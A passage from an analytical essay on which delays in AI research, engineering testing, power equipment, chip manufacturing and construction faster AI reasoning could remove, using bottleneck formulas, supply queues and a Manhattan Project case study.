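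Better thinking could shorten such a trial by producing a better drug. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks they arguably should have needed only about two. Recruiting ten times as many patients would also help, because deaths would accumulate ten times as fast. But neither would reveal a side effect that appears in the third year. Amodei acknowledges this problem for drugs against ageing, which act over decades, and says researchers would need reliable early signs of ageing. To confirm that an early sign is reliable, though, researchers have to compare it with what eventually happens to people.

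Engineers meet the same difficulty in endurance tests. A rubber seal that must last 20 years at 20 °C would take 20 years to test directly, so engineers heat it. By a common rule of thumb, many chemical reactions double in speed with every 10 °C rise. At 80 °C the seal would then age 64 times as fast, and the test would take 114 days. The result is valid only if heat speeds up the process that would destroy the seal in use. If seals in service usually crack from repeated bending, a bad seal could pass the hot test. AI copies can look for such mistakes, but records of seals that failed in use would probably help them more than further thought.

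### Estimating test time

To estimate how long a project's tests will take, a planner needs to count rounds. A round is a set of tests that can run at the same time because none of them depends on another's result. If engineers try 40 alloys at once and choose the next 40 after seeing the results, they have completed one round, not 40. For each group of tests,

test time = number of rounds × time per round

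The time per round includes making the samples, running the tests and reading the instruments. If 40 samples each need a furnace and the team has only ten furnaces, the round must include time for four batches. The time engineers spend analysing results and choosing the next samples counts as thinking time, which fast AI copies can reduce to almost nothing.

The next step is to ask which rounds a simulation could replace. A hypothetical turbine project shows how the numbers combine.

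| Tests | Rounds now | Weeks per round | Rounds simulation can replace | Weeks now | Weeks left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blade shape, in a wind tunnel | 5 | 3 | 4 | 15 | 3 |
| Blade coating, in hot gas | 4 | 6 | 1 | 24 | 18 |
| Endurance run of the whole engine | 1 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Simulation shortens the testing schedule from 44 weeks to 38. The tests add up to 59 weeks without simulation and 41 with it, but different people can test the shape and the coating at the same time. All six weeks saved come from replacing one round of coating tests. Replacing four wind-tunnel rounds doesn't shorten the schedule, because the coating tests take longer.

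The planner should therefore examine that one round closely, asking whether anyone has compared the simulator's predictions with real tests, whether the predictions came before the results, and whether the tests covered similar materials and temperatures. If engineers adjusted the simulator until it matched ten old tests, the match shows only that it can reproduce those ten. Accurate predictions for metal blades would also be poor evidence that the simulator is accurate for ceramic ones.

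Skipping a round can delay the project if the simulator is wrong. If there is a 20% chance that a bad coating gets through and the team has to repeat the 20-week endurance run, the expected delay is four weeks, which cuts the average saving from six weeks to two. At a 30% chance, the simulation saves no time on average. A cautious team could run the real coating test alongside the start of the endurance run and stop the run early if the coating fails.

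### AI research and the limits of experiment compute

AI research faces these delays too, even though its experiments are programs. To find out whether a change improves a large model, researchers usually have to train one, which can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. A shortage of experiment compute, the computing power for such tests, can hold up AI research just as a shortage of furnaces can hold up an engineering project.

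Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine each employee replaced by 30 copies with the same skills but thinking 30 times as fast, for 900 times as much research labour. In this scenario, the copies had their own chips, while compute for experiments and training kept growing at its recent rate.

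The table converts the researchers' answers into speed-up factors. The years in brackets show how much ordinary progress each estimate covers. The rows on bugs, experiment design and smaller experiments apply only to the experimental part of a project.

| | Researcher 1 | Researcher 2 | Researcher 3 | Researcher 4 | Researcher 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One past project | 1.5 | 2–10 | 8–11, possibly 35–120 | 10 | No estimate |
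| AI progress as a whole | 1.5 (3 years), 2–2.5 (10 years), 3 (30 years) | 3.3 (5 years) | 20 (60 years) | 10 (3 years), 2.5–3.3 (10 years) | 3 (3 years), 5–10 (10 years) |
| No bugs | 1.3 | 1.5–2 | 2–5 | 2–5 | 1.05 |
| Better-designed experiments | 1.15 | Less than for bugs | 2–4 | 2–5 | 1.1–1.15 |
| Smaller experiments where possible | 1.05 | More than for bugs | 10 | Very large | 1.15–1.2 |
| Better priorities | 1.2 | About the same as for bugs | 10–100 | Hardly any | 1.05 |

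Forethought summarises the researchers' overall estimates as ranging from 2 to 20 times faster progress with 900 times the labour. If the speed-up is a power of the amount of labour, as in the λ formula for duplicated effort, the exponent is between about 0.1 and 0.44.

Most of the five researchers named the running time of experiments as the main limit. One said that experiments were already waiting for chips. Small experiments take little compute and are held up more by the time people need to write the code, so abundant labour would help most with those. However, some methods work only in large models. One researcher gave the example of training on human feedback, which improves GPT-4 but may not improve the much smaller GPT-2. AI copies that tested it only on small models could have rejected one of the most useful techniques in the field.

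The researchers disagreed about priorities, with estimates ranging from almost no gain to a hundredfold one. Researcher 2 also expected a twofold gain from each of four technical improvements. These gains would multiply to 16 if they were independent, but Researcher 2 put overall progress at only 3.3 times the normal pace. These estimates are rough guesses from five people who already knew the interviewers and had never seen an automated company. They are more useful for showing where researchers expected to wait than for predicting how long the waits would be.

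Robotics and fusion need data from the real world, which would arrive very slowly compared with the copies' thinking. One researcher therefore suggested that the best use of the copies might be to design laboratories that return results faster.

### Whether researchers can replace chips

Forecasters disagree about how much adding researchers, or making them better, could compensate for a fixed supply of experiment compute. In the constant-elasticity formula, the answer depends on r. Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's analysis of compute bottlenecks, puts r between −0.2 and 0. He argues that researchers need experiments rather than compute itself. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability.

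Sceptics reply that the useful experiments are those close in size to the largest models, and that better algorithms don't increase their number because companies use the gains to train larger models. According to Davidson, the past decade is evidence against this argument. The largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell, but algorithms kept improving.

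Davidson also says that AI companies need only one route to better AI that avoids large experiments, such as predicting from small ones or building better tools around existing models. He gives a 10 to 40% chance that, despite the bottleneck, software alone could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year. He expects where r falls within his range to matter little until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But if the formula weights the two inputs equally, r already matters when labour has grown a thousandfold, since research then speeds up 32 times at r = 0 and only 10 times at r = −0.2.

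A commenter on Forethought's analysis pointed out a deeper problem with the formula, using the example of a company with today's chips and only one slow researcher. A typical estimate of r would imply that billions of superintelligent researchers could make this company only a few times faster, yet existing companies with ordinary staff are already far faster than that. The ceiling depends on which input is scarce at the start, so a planner should find out whether researchers or machines are in short supply before using the formula.

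Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure directly how well compute and staff substitute for each other. They used 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024, to see how the companies' mix of chips and staff changed as chips became cheaper relative to wages. If companies buy far more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper, the two are probably good substitutes.

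They measured this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is related to r by r = (σ − 1)/σ. Inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. They estimated σ at 2.58 using raw compute, and at −0.10 when they counted near-frontier experiments instead. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments. With equal weights, a thousandfold increase in researchers would speed up research about 330 times under the first estimate and not at all if σ is zero.

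The data are too weak to decide between them. Whitfill and Wu had one report of how OpenAI divided its spending between research and training in 2024, and applied the same ratio to every company and year. This in effect assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, so they warn that the second estimate in particular "could be badly wrong". Their staff numbers also include people who do no research.

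Later work has not settled the question. Cunningham and colleagues list experiment compute among several possible bottlenecks, along with human labour and the compute for running and training models. Tadepalli omits experiment compute from his October 2026 model and leaves a full account of its role to future research.

### The bet against Amdahl's law

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, brought the argument to a wider public. They estimated how long people would take to reach superintelligence without AI help or more chips, then divided the time for each stage by the speed-up they expected from AI. They expected a speed-up of 5 from an AI that could do all of a company's coding, 25 from one that matched the best AI researchers, 250 from a far better researcher and 2,000 from superintelligence. The last stage would take people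 about 95 years. With a speed-up between 250 and 2,000, it would take between 17 days and four and a half months.

Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur, objected in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* that work can go 2,000 times faster only if the parts AI cannot speed up made up less than 0.05% of the original work. AI development includes collecting data, designing evaluations and managing training runs, and Newman expected some of these to be hard to automate.

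The scenario had already addressed a version of this objection. It argued that if running experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI can't speed it up at all, AI could still more than double progress by choosing much better experiments. Newman answered that AI development involves many different activities, and that skill in one will not always make up for slowness in another.

Readers commenting on the essay pointed out that *AI 2027* defines its stages strictly. An AI counts as a superhuman researcher only if it can do the whole of a top researcher's job, including whatever would otherwise hold the work up. Newman agreed that his use of Amdahl's law had rested mainly on misunderstanding these definitions. One commenter added that the dispute should be about compute. He argued that a billion fast copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians would surely speed up pure mathematics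 more than a thousandfold, so if AI research can't speed up as much, the cause must be something that mathematicians don't need.

The replies answer the objection about tasks that AI does badly, but they make each stage harder to reach and don't remove the wait for experiments. An AI that outperformed every engineer at every task would still have to run the 20-week endurance test in the turbine example, unless it found a faster way to learn the same thing.

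### Choosing better experiments

Until recently, forecasters had to guess how far better experiments could make up for running fewer. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this in *TasteVal* for small problems in AI research. They wrote eight new tasks, such as choosing the best training text for a small language model. For each task, AI models and human experts separately planned experiments and interpreted the results, while another AI did the coding for both. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip and ran one experiment at a time. There were 24 experts, with at least two per task, and the AI models were compared only with the best human attempt on each task.

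The experts needed 2.3 times as much computing time as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Each attempt cost $282 for the model and $9,123 for a person. The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But the quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no sign of acceleration.

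The experiments ran one after another, so the result concerns waiting time as well as cost. Jaffe and Sherburn note that savings in time and cost are not interchangeable, because a longer run allows more rounds of learning, while a larger cluster only allows more experiments in each round.

A team could skip some experiments if models could predict their results. In one test, models saw each of 1,173 experiments, along with the earlier scores from the same attempt, and estimated the next score. They closed about half of the gap between the accuracy of guessing that the score would not change and the best accuracy that random variation allows. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap by about October 2030. For now, a team that relied on these predictions instead of running the experiments would often be misled.

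Extra thinking between experiments had a less certain effect. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking while it waited for results, its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38 and its cost rose by 53%. The confidence interval for the efficiency factor runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the result is consistent with no gain.

The test's fast, clear scores favour AI. Hiding the scoring method on four of the tasks roughly halved the models' efficiency, though the sample was too small to be sure. The best human experts repeated experiments to see whether an improvement was just luck, but the models rarely did. An AI reviewer found no entirely new ideas in 540 final submissions and about 1,600 other experiments, and the human submissions contained none either.

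Jaffe and Sherburn put their result into the forecasting model from the group behind *AI 2027*. The estimated chance that better choice of experiments alone produces accelerating progress rises from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moves from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that a trend measured on one chip also holds for experiments on thousands.

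Physical tests differ even more from the benchmark, partly because they often run in long rounds. If the 2.3-fold gain carried over to the turbine's coating tests, 18 weeks of testing would shrink to about eight. But each round takes six weeks, so the team would probably need two rounds, or 12 weeks. However good the copies became at choosing what to test, testing would take at least six weeks unless the team had a faster test or enough confidence to skip testing.

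### Faster staff and faster progress

By 2026, AI companies had begun to see the difference between how fast their staff worked and how fast their models improved. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR calculated that, under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold increase in code still implies that coding agents more than doubled individual researchers' productivity.

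The AI evaluator METR then examined Anthropic between August and October 2026, using internal data, test scores of unreleased models and interviews. As Globaia reports, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 to 1.8 times the earlier rate. The gain came mainly from AI helping researchers, since AI could not yet by itself make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

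Eight times as much code therefore accompanied about twice as much progress. A shortage of experiment compute could explain part of the difference, but so could longer code, less useful code or time spent reviewing code, and METR's figures don't separate these causes. In Naam's figures for OpenAI, token use likewise grew far faster than the number of experiments.

Staff surveys can't replace measurement. In May 2026, METR reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its employees, and found that the survey provided little evidence. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds up their work. An engineering firm could likewise rely on weak evidence by counting drawings. It would learn more by recording how many rounds of tests it completes each month and how many rounds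 each design needs before it passes.

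## Which construction and manufacturing delays better thinking can remove

In the 60-month example project, the building stage takes 24 months, but crews spend some of that time redoing work or waiting. They may lose a week tearing out a wall because a duct won't fit through it, another waiting for a crane, and several more waiting for concrete to harden. AI copies could have noticed the misplaced duct and perhaps booked the crane for a better time, but they couldn't have made the concrete harden sooner. A planner therefore has to divide the building stage by cause of delay, as well as dividing the whole project by kind of work.

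| Cause of delay | Effect of unlimited thinking | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Design errors and rework | Removes most of it | Computers can find clashes and wrong calculations before work starts, but not careless workmanship |
| Poor sequencing | Removes most of it | Planners usually have the information and lack the time to keep revising the schedule |
| Queues for scarce equipment | Shortens the wait for one buyer, but for all buyers only if factories produce more | The rate of production sets the length of the queue |
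| Permits | Shortens them | Copies can write and read applications, but hearings, notice periods and lawsuits remain |
| The building work itself | Shortens it somewhat | Simpler designs and better-directed crews help, but people and machines still have to move the material |
| Process times | Leaves them unchanged, unless engineers choose another process | Heat, chemistry and the strength of materials set the pace |
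| Climb to full yield | Shortens it | Finding the causes of defects is thinking, but each round of production takes weeks |

Sequencing matters more than it may seem, because small delays combine. Suppose a task can't start until five others have finished. If each of the five has an 80% chance of finishing on time, independently of the others, the task has only a 33% chance of starting on time. If better planning raises each one's chance to 95%, the task's chance rises to 77%.

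A given process takes a fixed time, but a designer could choose a different process. For example, they could use a concrete mix that hardens faster, or have a factory cast the beams while crews are still digging the foundations.

### Gas turbines and transformers

Many projects wait longest for equipment made by another company. GE Vernova, one of the three main makers of large gas turbines for power stations, was taking reservations in July 2026 for delivery in 2031. According to Utility Dive, its competitors Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries were also booking four to five years ahead. A month earlier, S&P Global had reported a slightly shorter queue at Siemens Energy, with no free slots until fiscal 2028 and the 2029 and 2030 slots filling quickly.

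The queue is long because customers are ordering turbines much faster than factories can make them. In the second quarter of 2026, GE Vernova shipped 3 gigawatts (GW) of turbines and signed orders and reservations for 20 GW. A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. The company expected to have 125 GW in its queue by the end of the year and planned to raise its annual production capacity from 20 GW to 30 GW by 2030.

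These figures let us estimate how much time better thinking inside the factories might save. If output grows evenly and every customer wants delivery as soon as possible, clearing the queue will take about 4.7 years. If AI copies made the factories 20% more productive from the first day, that would fall to four years. Even if they doubled output immediately, a new customer would wait two and a half years.

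Adding machinery also takes time. GE Vernova expects to have installed about 80% of the equipment for its expansion by the end of 2027, but new machines typically need another six to 12 months to reach planned output, according to MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027*. By then the company expects to have sold nearly all its production through 2032, so orders are growing faster than capacity.

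One buyer can shorten its own wait more than the market as a whole can. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Chevron ordered seven large turbines about two years before it signed the contract to supply Microsoft with their electricity. The turbines took as long to make as anyone else's, but about two years of the wait had passed before the project had a customer. AI copies could help companies predict what they will need, though someone would still have to risk the deposit. A buyer could also pay for another customer's place in the queue or obtain government priority, but either would make another customer wait longer.

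Large power transformers, which change voltage so that power stations and data centres can connect to high-voltage lines, are also scarce. American buyers waited an average of 128 weeks for one in the second quarter of 2025, according to a survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie cited in Power Magazine's *Transformers in 2026*. The International Energy Agency's *Building the Future Transmission Grid* (2025) gives waits of up to four years. By October 2026 the investment bank Jefferies put lead times at three to four years for Hitachi Energy and four to five for Siemens Energy, according to Financial Express' *Jefferies names 2 transformer stocks with up to 70% upside*.

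*24+ Month Lead Times* (Fayyaz, 2026) notes that transformers typically took seven to 14 months to arrive before the pandemic. If manufacturers could design, build and deliver one within 14 months then, at least 15 of the 29 months that delivery now averages in the United States are probably spent waiting for a factory slot or for parts.

The wait has several causes. Growth in renewable energy drives much of the demand for the transformers that connect power stations to the grid, since each new project needs one, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap*. S&P Global reports that manufacturers had cut capacity when demand was weak, and that skilled workers still wind the copper coils by hand. Parts are also scarce. T&D World's *Powering the Grid* reports that Hitachi Energy calls insulation one of the most critical bottlenecks and is building an insulation factory in Ontario, due for completion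 by 2028. A transformer factory that doubled its assembly staff might run out of insulation sooner.

Patrick Tarver, a transformer broker, disputes that there is a shortage. He told Power Magazine that he could deliver a standard substation transformer 12 to 14 months after the customer approves the engineering drawings. He instead blames utilities' approved-supplier lists and layers of internal rules, which keep other manufacturers from reaching anyone who could approve them. Tarver earns a 12 to 15% margin on such sales, and the magazine found his claim difficult to validate.

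If Tarver is right, AI copies could save one buyer more than a year by finding other suppliers and checking their quality records, because this work is almost all thinking. The saving would shrink if thousands of buyers did the same and filled those suppliers' order books. More standard designs would help everyone, since a buyer could then accept a transformer from any of several factories. RAND's *Supply Chain Vulnerabilities May Worsen Critical Electrical Equipment Bottlenecks* recommends greater standardisation for this reason.

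### Chip factories

A new chip factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full production, with "no shortcuts", according to C. C. Wei, the chief executive of TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker. Wei was answering a question about Elon Musk's plans to make chips, SemiWiki reports. He has an interest in discouraging new competitors, but TSMC's own record is similar. It started building its first Arizona factory in April 2021 and, according to Focus Taiwan, began commercial production there three and a half years later, in the last quarter of 2024.

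Part of the delay comes from waiting for machinery. Only one company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and it delivers a few dozen a year. A chipmaker can order them while the building is still going up, so the wait doesn't have to extend the project, but it can't get more machines by planning better.

Money can't quickly remove the delay either. TSMC raised its planned investment from about $41 billion in 2025 to between $52 billion and $56 billion in 2026. Its next factories for advanced 3-nanometre chips still won't start volume production until 2027 in Taiwan and Arizona and 2028 in Japan, according to techsoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*. TSMC is also adding capacity without a new building by converting machines that made an older type of chip. AI copies might well find more such opportunities, though every conversion reduces the supply of something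 else.

Once the factory is running, a wafer (the silicon disc on which chips are made) takes about 12 weeks on average to pass through it, or 14 to 20 weeks for advanced chips, according to the US Semiconductor Industry Association. Wafers spend much of that time waiting for machines. For a single machine, a common approximation is

average wait = u / (1 − u) × v × processing time

Here u is the fraction of time the machine is busy, and v measures how irregular the arrivals and processing times are, with v = 1 if both are random. At u = 0.9 and v = 1, a wafer waits nine hours for every hour of processing. If better scheduling halved v, it would wait four and a half. The owner could get a similar result by buying enough machines to bring u down to 0.8, but this very expensive equipment would then be idle more often. Neither change would shorten the time a wafer spends inside a furnace.

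A factory also has to raise its yield, the share of chips that work. In the simplest model, where defects fall at random on the wafer,

yield = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of the chip in square centimetres and D is the number of defects per square centimetre.

| Defects per cm² | Yield of a 1 cm² chip | Yield of an 8 cm² chip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 67% | 4% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% |

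The largest AI chips have an area of about 8 cm², so a new factory's defects affect a larger share of them than of smaller chips. Manufacturers recover some of the loss by switching off the faulty parts of a chip and selling the rest.

Intel's 18A manufacturing process shows how long it can take to raise chip yields. In October 2025 yields were high enough for Intel to ship processors but too low for normal profits, and its finance chief, David Zinsner, did not expect industry-standard yields until 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's pivotal 18A process is making steady progress but still lags behind*. TrendForce's *Intel 18A Yields Up 7%–8% Monthly as 2H26 Customers Expected* (2026) reports that by May 2026 yields were improving by 7 to 8% a month. If those gains compound, yield would double in nine or ten months.

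In July, outside analysts estimated that defects had fallen to about 0.1 per square centimetre after several months of volume production, according to TechSpot's *Intel troubled 18A chip process finally running smoothly*. Intel was more cautious in June, when Zinsner said the company was ahead of schedule but still aimed to reach its yield target by the end of 2027.

TrendForce reports that Zinsner also told investors that sharing more production data with suppliers had made a dramatic difference to yields. Intel already had this information, so more or better analysis could have produced the improvement earlier. But engineers have to wait for new wafers to see how a change works. If a wafer takes 14 to 20 weeks to finish, they can see the full effect of a change, adjust it and try again only about three times a year. Testing a few steps at a time gives quicker answers, and AI copies could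 plan hundreds of different tests for each round, but some defects appear only in the finished chip.

### An AI data centre and its grid connection

A data centre takes one to three years to build, but the power generation and transmission to supply it can take around a decade, according to Andreas Schierenbeck in Mint's *Power equipment makers struggle to keep pace with India's data centre boom*. Schierenbeck is the chief executive of Hitachi Energy, which sells transmission equipment. The decade-long wait is for new infrastructure, so a data centre near a power line with spare capacity could open much sooner.

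A hypothetical data centre shows how these times combine. Design takes six months and construction takes 24. The owner orders a transformer when the design is finished and waits 29 months for it, the average wait in the United States. Once the building is ready and the transformer has arrived, crews need three months to install and test everything.

| What changes | Building ready (month) | Transformer arrives (month) | Data centre opens (month) |
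|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 35 | 38 |
| Instant design | 24 | 29 | 32 |
| Instant design, building work twice as fast | 12 | 29 | 32 |
| Instant design, transformer ordered a year before the project starts | 24 | 17 | 27 |
| Instant design, supplier delivers in 13 months | 24 | 13 | 27 |
| Instant design, 13-month supplier, building work twice as fast | 12 | 13 | 16 |

Doubling the speed of the building work saves no time with the usual supplier, but it saves 11 months if the supplier is as fast as Tarver claims to be. An owner should therefore have AI copies find a transformer before they try to improve the construction schedule.

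If the site also needs a new transmission line that takes five years, the data centre can't run on grid power before month 60 in any of these cases. The IEA names permits as the main cause of delay for transmission projects, particularly in rich countries. AI copies could survey routes and speed up the paperwork, but they couldn't make a landowner agree to a pylon or shorten a court case. Cables add two to three years, or more than five for the direct-current cables often used over long distances. The owner can order some of them while the permit is pending.

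A project may not need a new power line. The IEA recommends monitoring existing lines in real time so that they can safely carry more power. A data centre could also agree to use less power in the few hours a year when the local grid is full, and move its computing to another time or place. Both options need more calculation but less new equipment, so they suit a world where many AI copies can do the calculation.

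Some developers plan to generate their own power instead. RAND finds that this can avoid some permits and grid delays but requires much of the same scarce equipment. Developers who avoid the wait for transmission may still have to wait for gas turbines.

### What made fast builds fast

Some projects have finished far ahead of these schedules. According to *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built its first Colossus data centre in just over four months, when 16 months would normally be considered very impressive for a similar project. Better planning may not explain all of the 12-month difference.

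But xAI started with a former Electrolux appliance factory in Memphis, which already had walls, a roof and road access. It brought in gas turbines on trailers and ran them for about a year before the county granted an air permit, on the grounds that temporary equipment didn't need one. It also had the money to buy about 100,000 of the most sought-after AI chips at once. Nobody has published a breakdown of the 12 months. Some of the saving surely came from good organisation, but AI copies could not give every developer an empty factory, spare turbines and a favourable interpretation of the permit rules.

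Berg and Ho also cite three gas-fired power stations in Egypt as evidence that even very large power projects can go much faster. Siemens and its partners built the nearly identical plants, with a combined capacity of 14.4 GW, in 27.5 months, whereas plants of more than 3 GW have typically taken about five years. Repeating one design saved time, and AI copies could help other builders do the same. But Siemens finished the project in 2018, when few other customers wanted large turbines. Today the same plan would probably begin with a wait of several years for turbines.

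The best-known wartime example is the Liberty ship, a simple cargo vessel. American yards built thousands of them during the Second World War. The first took 244 days to build. By 1943 the average was about six weeks, and one yard set a record by launching a ship less than five days after laying its keel. Workers had assembled huge sections of that ship beforehand, so the five days leave out much of the work.

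Planning accounts for an important part of the improvement. The yards used one standard design, welded sections together away from the slipway and lifted them into place, which let many crews work at the same time. The government also paid for new yards and cranes, gave shipbuilders priority for steel and kept the yards open day and night. Even without new ideas, working three eight-hour shifts instead of one can finish a job in as little as a third of the time.

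### Learning by doing

Shipbuilders also became faster because they had built so many ships. Economists call this learning by doing. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright described it with a formula that people still use:

C(n) = C(1) × n^(−b)

C(n) is the cost of the nth unit, or the working hours needed to make it. In Wright's data for aircraft, b was about 0.32, so labour per aircraft fell by about 20% each time cumulative output doubled. If the first aircraft takes 100,000 hours, the second takes 80,000, the fourth 64,000 and the thousandth about 11,000.

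Forethought has collected estimates of how often cumulative output must double before costs halve. They convert into Wright's terms as follows.

| Industry | Doublings needed to halve the cost | Fall in cost at each doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 | 50% to 7% |
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 | 50% to 24% |
| Energy | 2 to 10 | 29% to 7% |
| The whole economy | 3 | 21% |

The estimate for the whole economy counts doublings of research spending rather than of goods produced, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. All such figures probably exaggerate how much people learn from production itself, because other things improve at the same time. The economist Peter Thompson showed in 2001 that earlier studies of Liberty ships had left out much of the investment in the shipyards, and that this investment explained a large part of the gain attributed to learning.

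A simulation can provide some of the experience in advance. Engineers can use one to rehearse the order of assembly, find bolts that no spanner can reach, and give workers practice before the first parts arrive. Suppose simulation teaches the factory in Wright's example as much as building 30 aircraft would. The first real aircraft then takes about 33,000 hours instead of 100,000. The thousandth takes about 11,000 hours with or without the simulation, because the experience of building 30 more aircraft adds little after 999. Simulation therefore helps most with one-off projects and small batches, which include most large engineering projects.

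Some knowledge appears only when people start making the product. Under a policy called "Copy Exactly", Intel used to copy its factories down to details that seemed irrelevant, because its engineers couldn't tell beforehand which ones affected yield. A simulator built by the same engineers would have left out any detail they didn't know mattered. At a transformer plant in Roanoke, Virginia, workers place spacers between the wires by hand and tie sections of the coil together. In E&E News' *How a transformer shortage threatens the grid*, an Alabama official calls such work "almost an art form". Cameras and force sensors could record what the best assemblers do, and AI copies could teach it to others, but the assemblers would have to make some coils first.

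Other faults show up only in use. An essay for the Modern War Institute gives the example of the P-51 Mustang, a Second World War fighter. Pilots reported poor range and performance at altitude, so engineers fitted a different engine. Better calculations might have predicted that problem, but would have been less likely to predict how mechanics on a muddy airfield would treat the aircraft.

### Human workers directed by AI

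AI copies might also speed up physical work by directing the people who do it. A builder could wear a camera and an earpiece while an AI system watched the work, warned of mistakes and explained the next step. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold before robots take over the work.

| Factor | Forethought's estimate | Evidence |
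|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | About 2 times | Differences in pay and output between workers |
| Better-run organisations | About 3 times | Differences in productivity between firms |
| More manual workers | About 2 times | Office workers changing jobs |

The factors multiply to 12, which Forethought rounds to 10. It calls the work a rough research note and says it is uncertain about the size of the gains.

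For individual workers, Forethought notes that American labourers earn between $13 and $26 an hour, and that the best workers within a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. Pay is weak evidence, because it also depends on local prices, experience and danger. The output studies are better evidence, but Forethought's estimate requires the average person to match someone three standard deviations above the mean, roughly the best worker in 700. Advice could close part of that gap by preventing mistakes and wasted trips, but it couldn't supply strength, steady hands or years of practice, and it would barely help someone whose pace depends on a crane.

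The factor of three for organisations comes from studies in which firms two standard deviations above the mean were 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average firm. Forethought chose two standard deviations rather than three because AI can't quickly change some causes of the productivity gap, such as equipment quality. Part of the remaining gap may still come from better machines or products rather than better management.

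A more direct measure comes from an experiment in which Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave randomly selected Indian textile factories several months of free management consulting. They reported in 2013 that productivity rose by 17% in the first year. AI managers might be much better than those consultants, and could supervise every machine all the time. But 17% is far less than 200%, and these factories had a lot of room for improvement.

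The manual workforce could in theory double if at least half of all workers now do non-manual work and AI takes over most of their jobs. But an accountant who becomes an electrician needs tools, training and a willingness to move to where the work is. American electricians usually train for four or five years, but constant AI guidance might let a beginner do simple tasks safely within weeks, with experienced people handling the rest.

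Extra workers also need machines. If the number of workers doubled and each became twice as productive, effective labour would rise fourfold. With equal weights and r = −0.4 in the constant-elasticity formula, output would rise only 1.8-fold if the stock of machines stayed the same. Multiplying by Forethought's factor of three for better organisation raises this to about 5.5-fold. Using the 17% gain from the Indian experiment instead gives 2.1-fold.

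Forethought seems to share some of this doubt. When it estimates how quickly factories could produce more factories, it lowers the combined gain from better workers and better firms from 6x to 2–4x, because building new factories quickly is difficult.

It says that AI direction could in principle spread "quite quickly", depending on regulation and how well people adapt, but gives no dates. Phones and earpieces could reach most building sites within months. Rearranging a factory takes longer, particularly if it must wait for new machines and then needs another six to 12 months to reach planned output. Retraining millions of office workers would probably take years. This evidence fits output rising by tens of per cent in the first year, and to a few times its original level over several years, better than a rapid tenfold increase.

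Raising output also doesn't shorten each project by the same factor. A country with ten times the construction capacity could build ten bridges at once without finishing any sooner. If crews' work takes 15 of the example project's 24 months of building, and hardening concrete, inspections and deliveries take the other nine, doubling the crews' pace would cut the total to 16.5 months, and a tenfold increase would cut it to 10.5.

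## A worked estimate from the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, combined difficult physics with large-scale construction, and its schedule is well documented. President Roosevelt approved the full-scale plants on 28 December 1942, and the first bomb was tested just under 31 months later, on 16 July 1945. This section estimates how much sooner the bomb could have been ready with unlimited expert thinking.

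Suppose AI copies can finish any design, calculation or schedule instantly from the day of approval. They know every measurement made by the end of 1942 but none made later. They can ask for new experiments, but these take as long as they did at the time. The project has the same workers, materials and factories, and General Leslie Groves, the army engineer in charge, follows good advice immediately.

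The project pursued two routes to a bomb. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, several plants enriched uranium by raising its share of uranium-235, the rare form that a uranium bomb needs. At Hanford, Washington, reactors turned part of their uranium fuel into plutonium, and chemical plants extracted the plutonium. A laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the bombs.

### Spending and dates

The spending figures, which run to the end of 1945, come from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. The dates come mainly from the Department of Energy's official history, *Manhattan Project* (2010).

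| Site | Spending ($ million) | Share | Construction began | Output began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-25, gaseous diffusion plant | 512 | 27% | May 1943 (power plant), September 1943 (main buildings) | February 1945 |
| Y-12, electromagnetic plant | 478 | 25% | February 1943 | Early 1944 |
| Hanford | 390 | 21% | August 1943 (first reactor site) | February 1945 |
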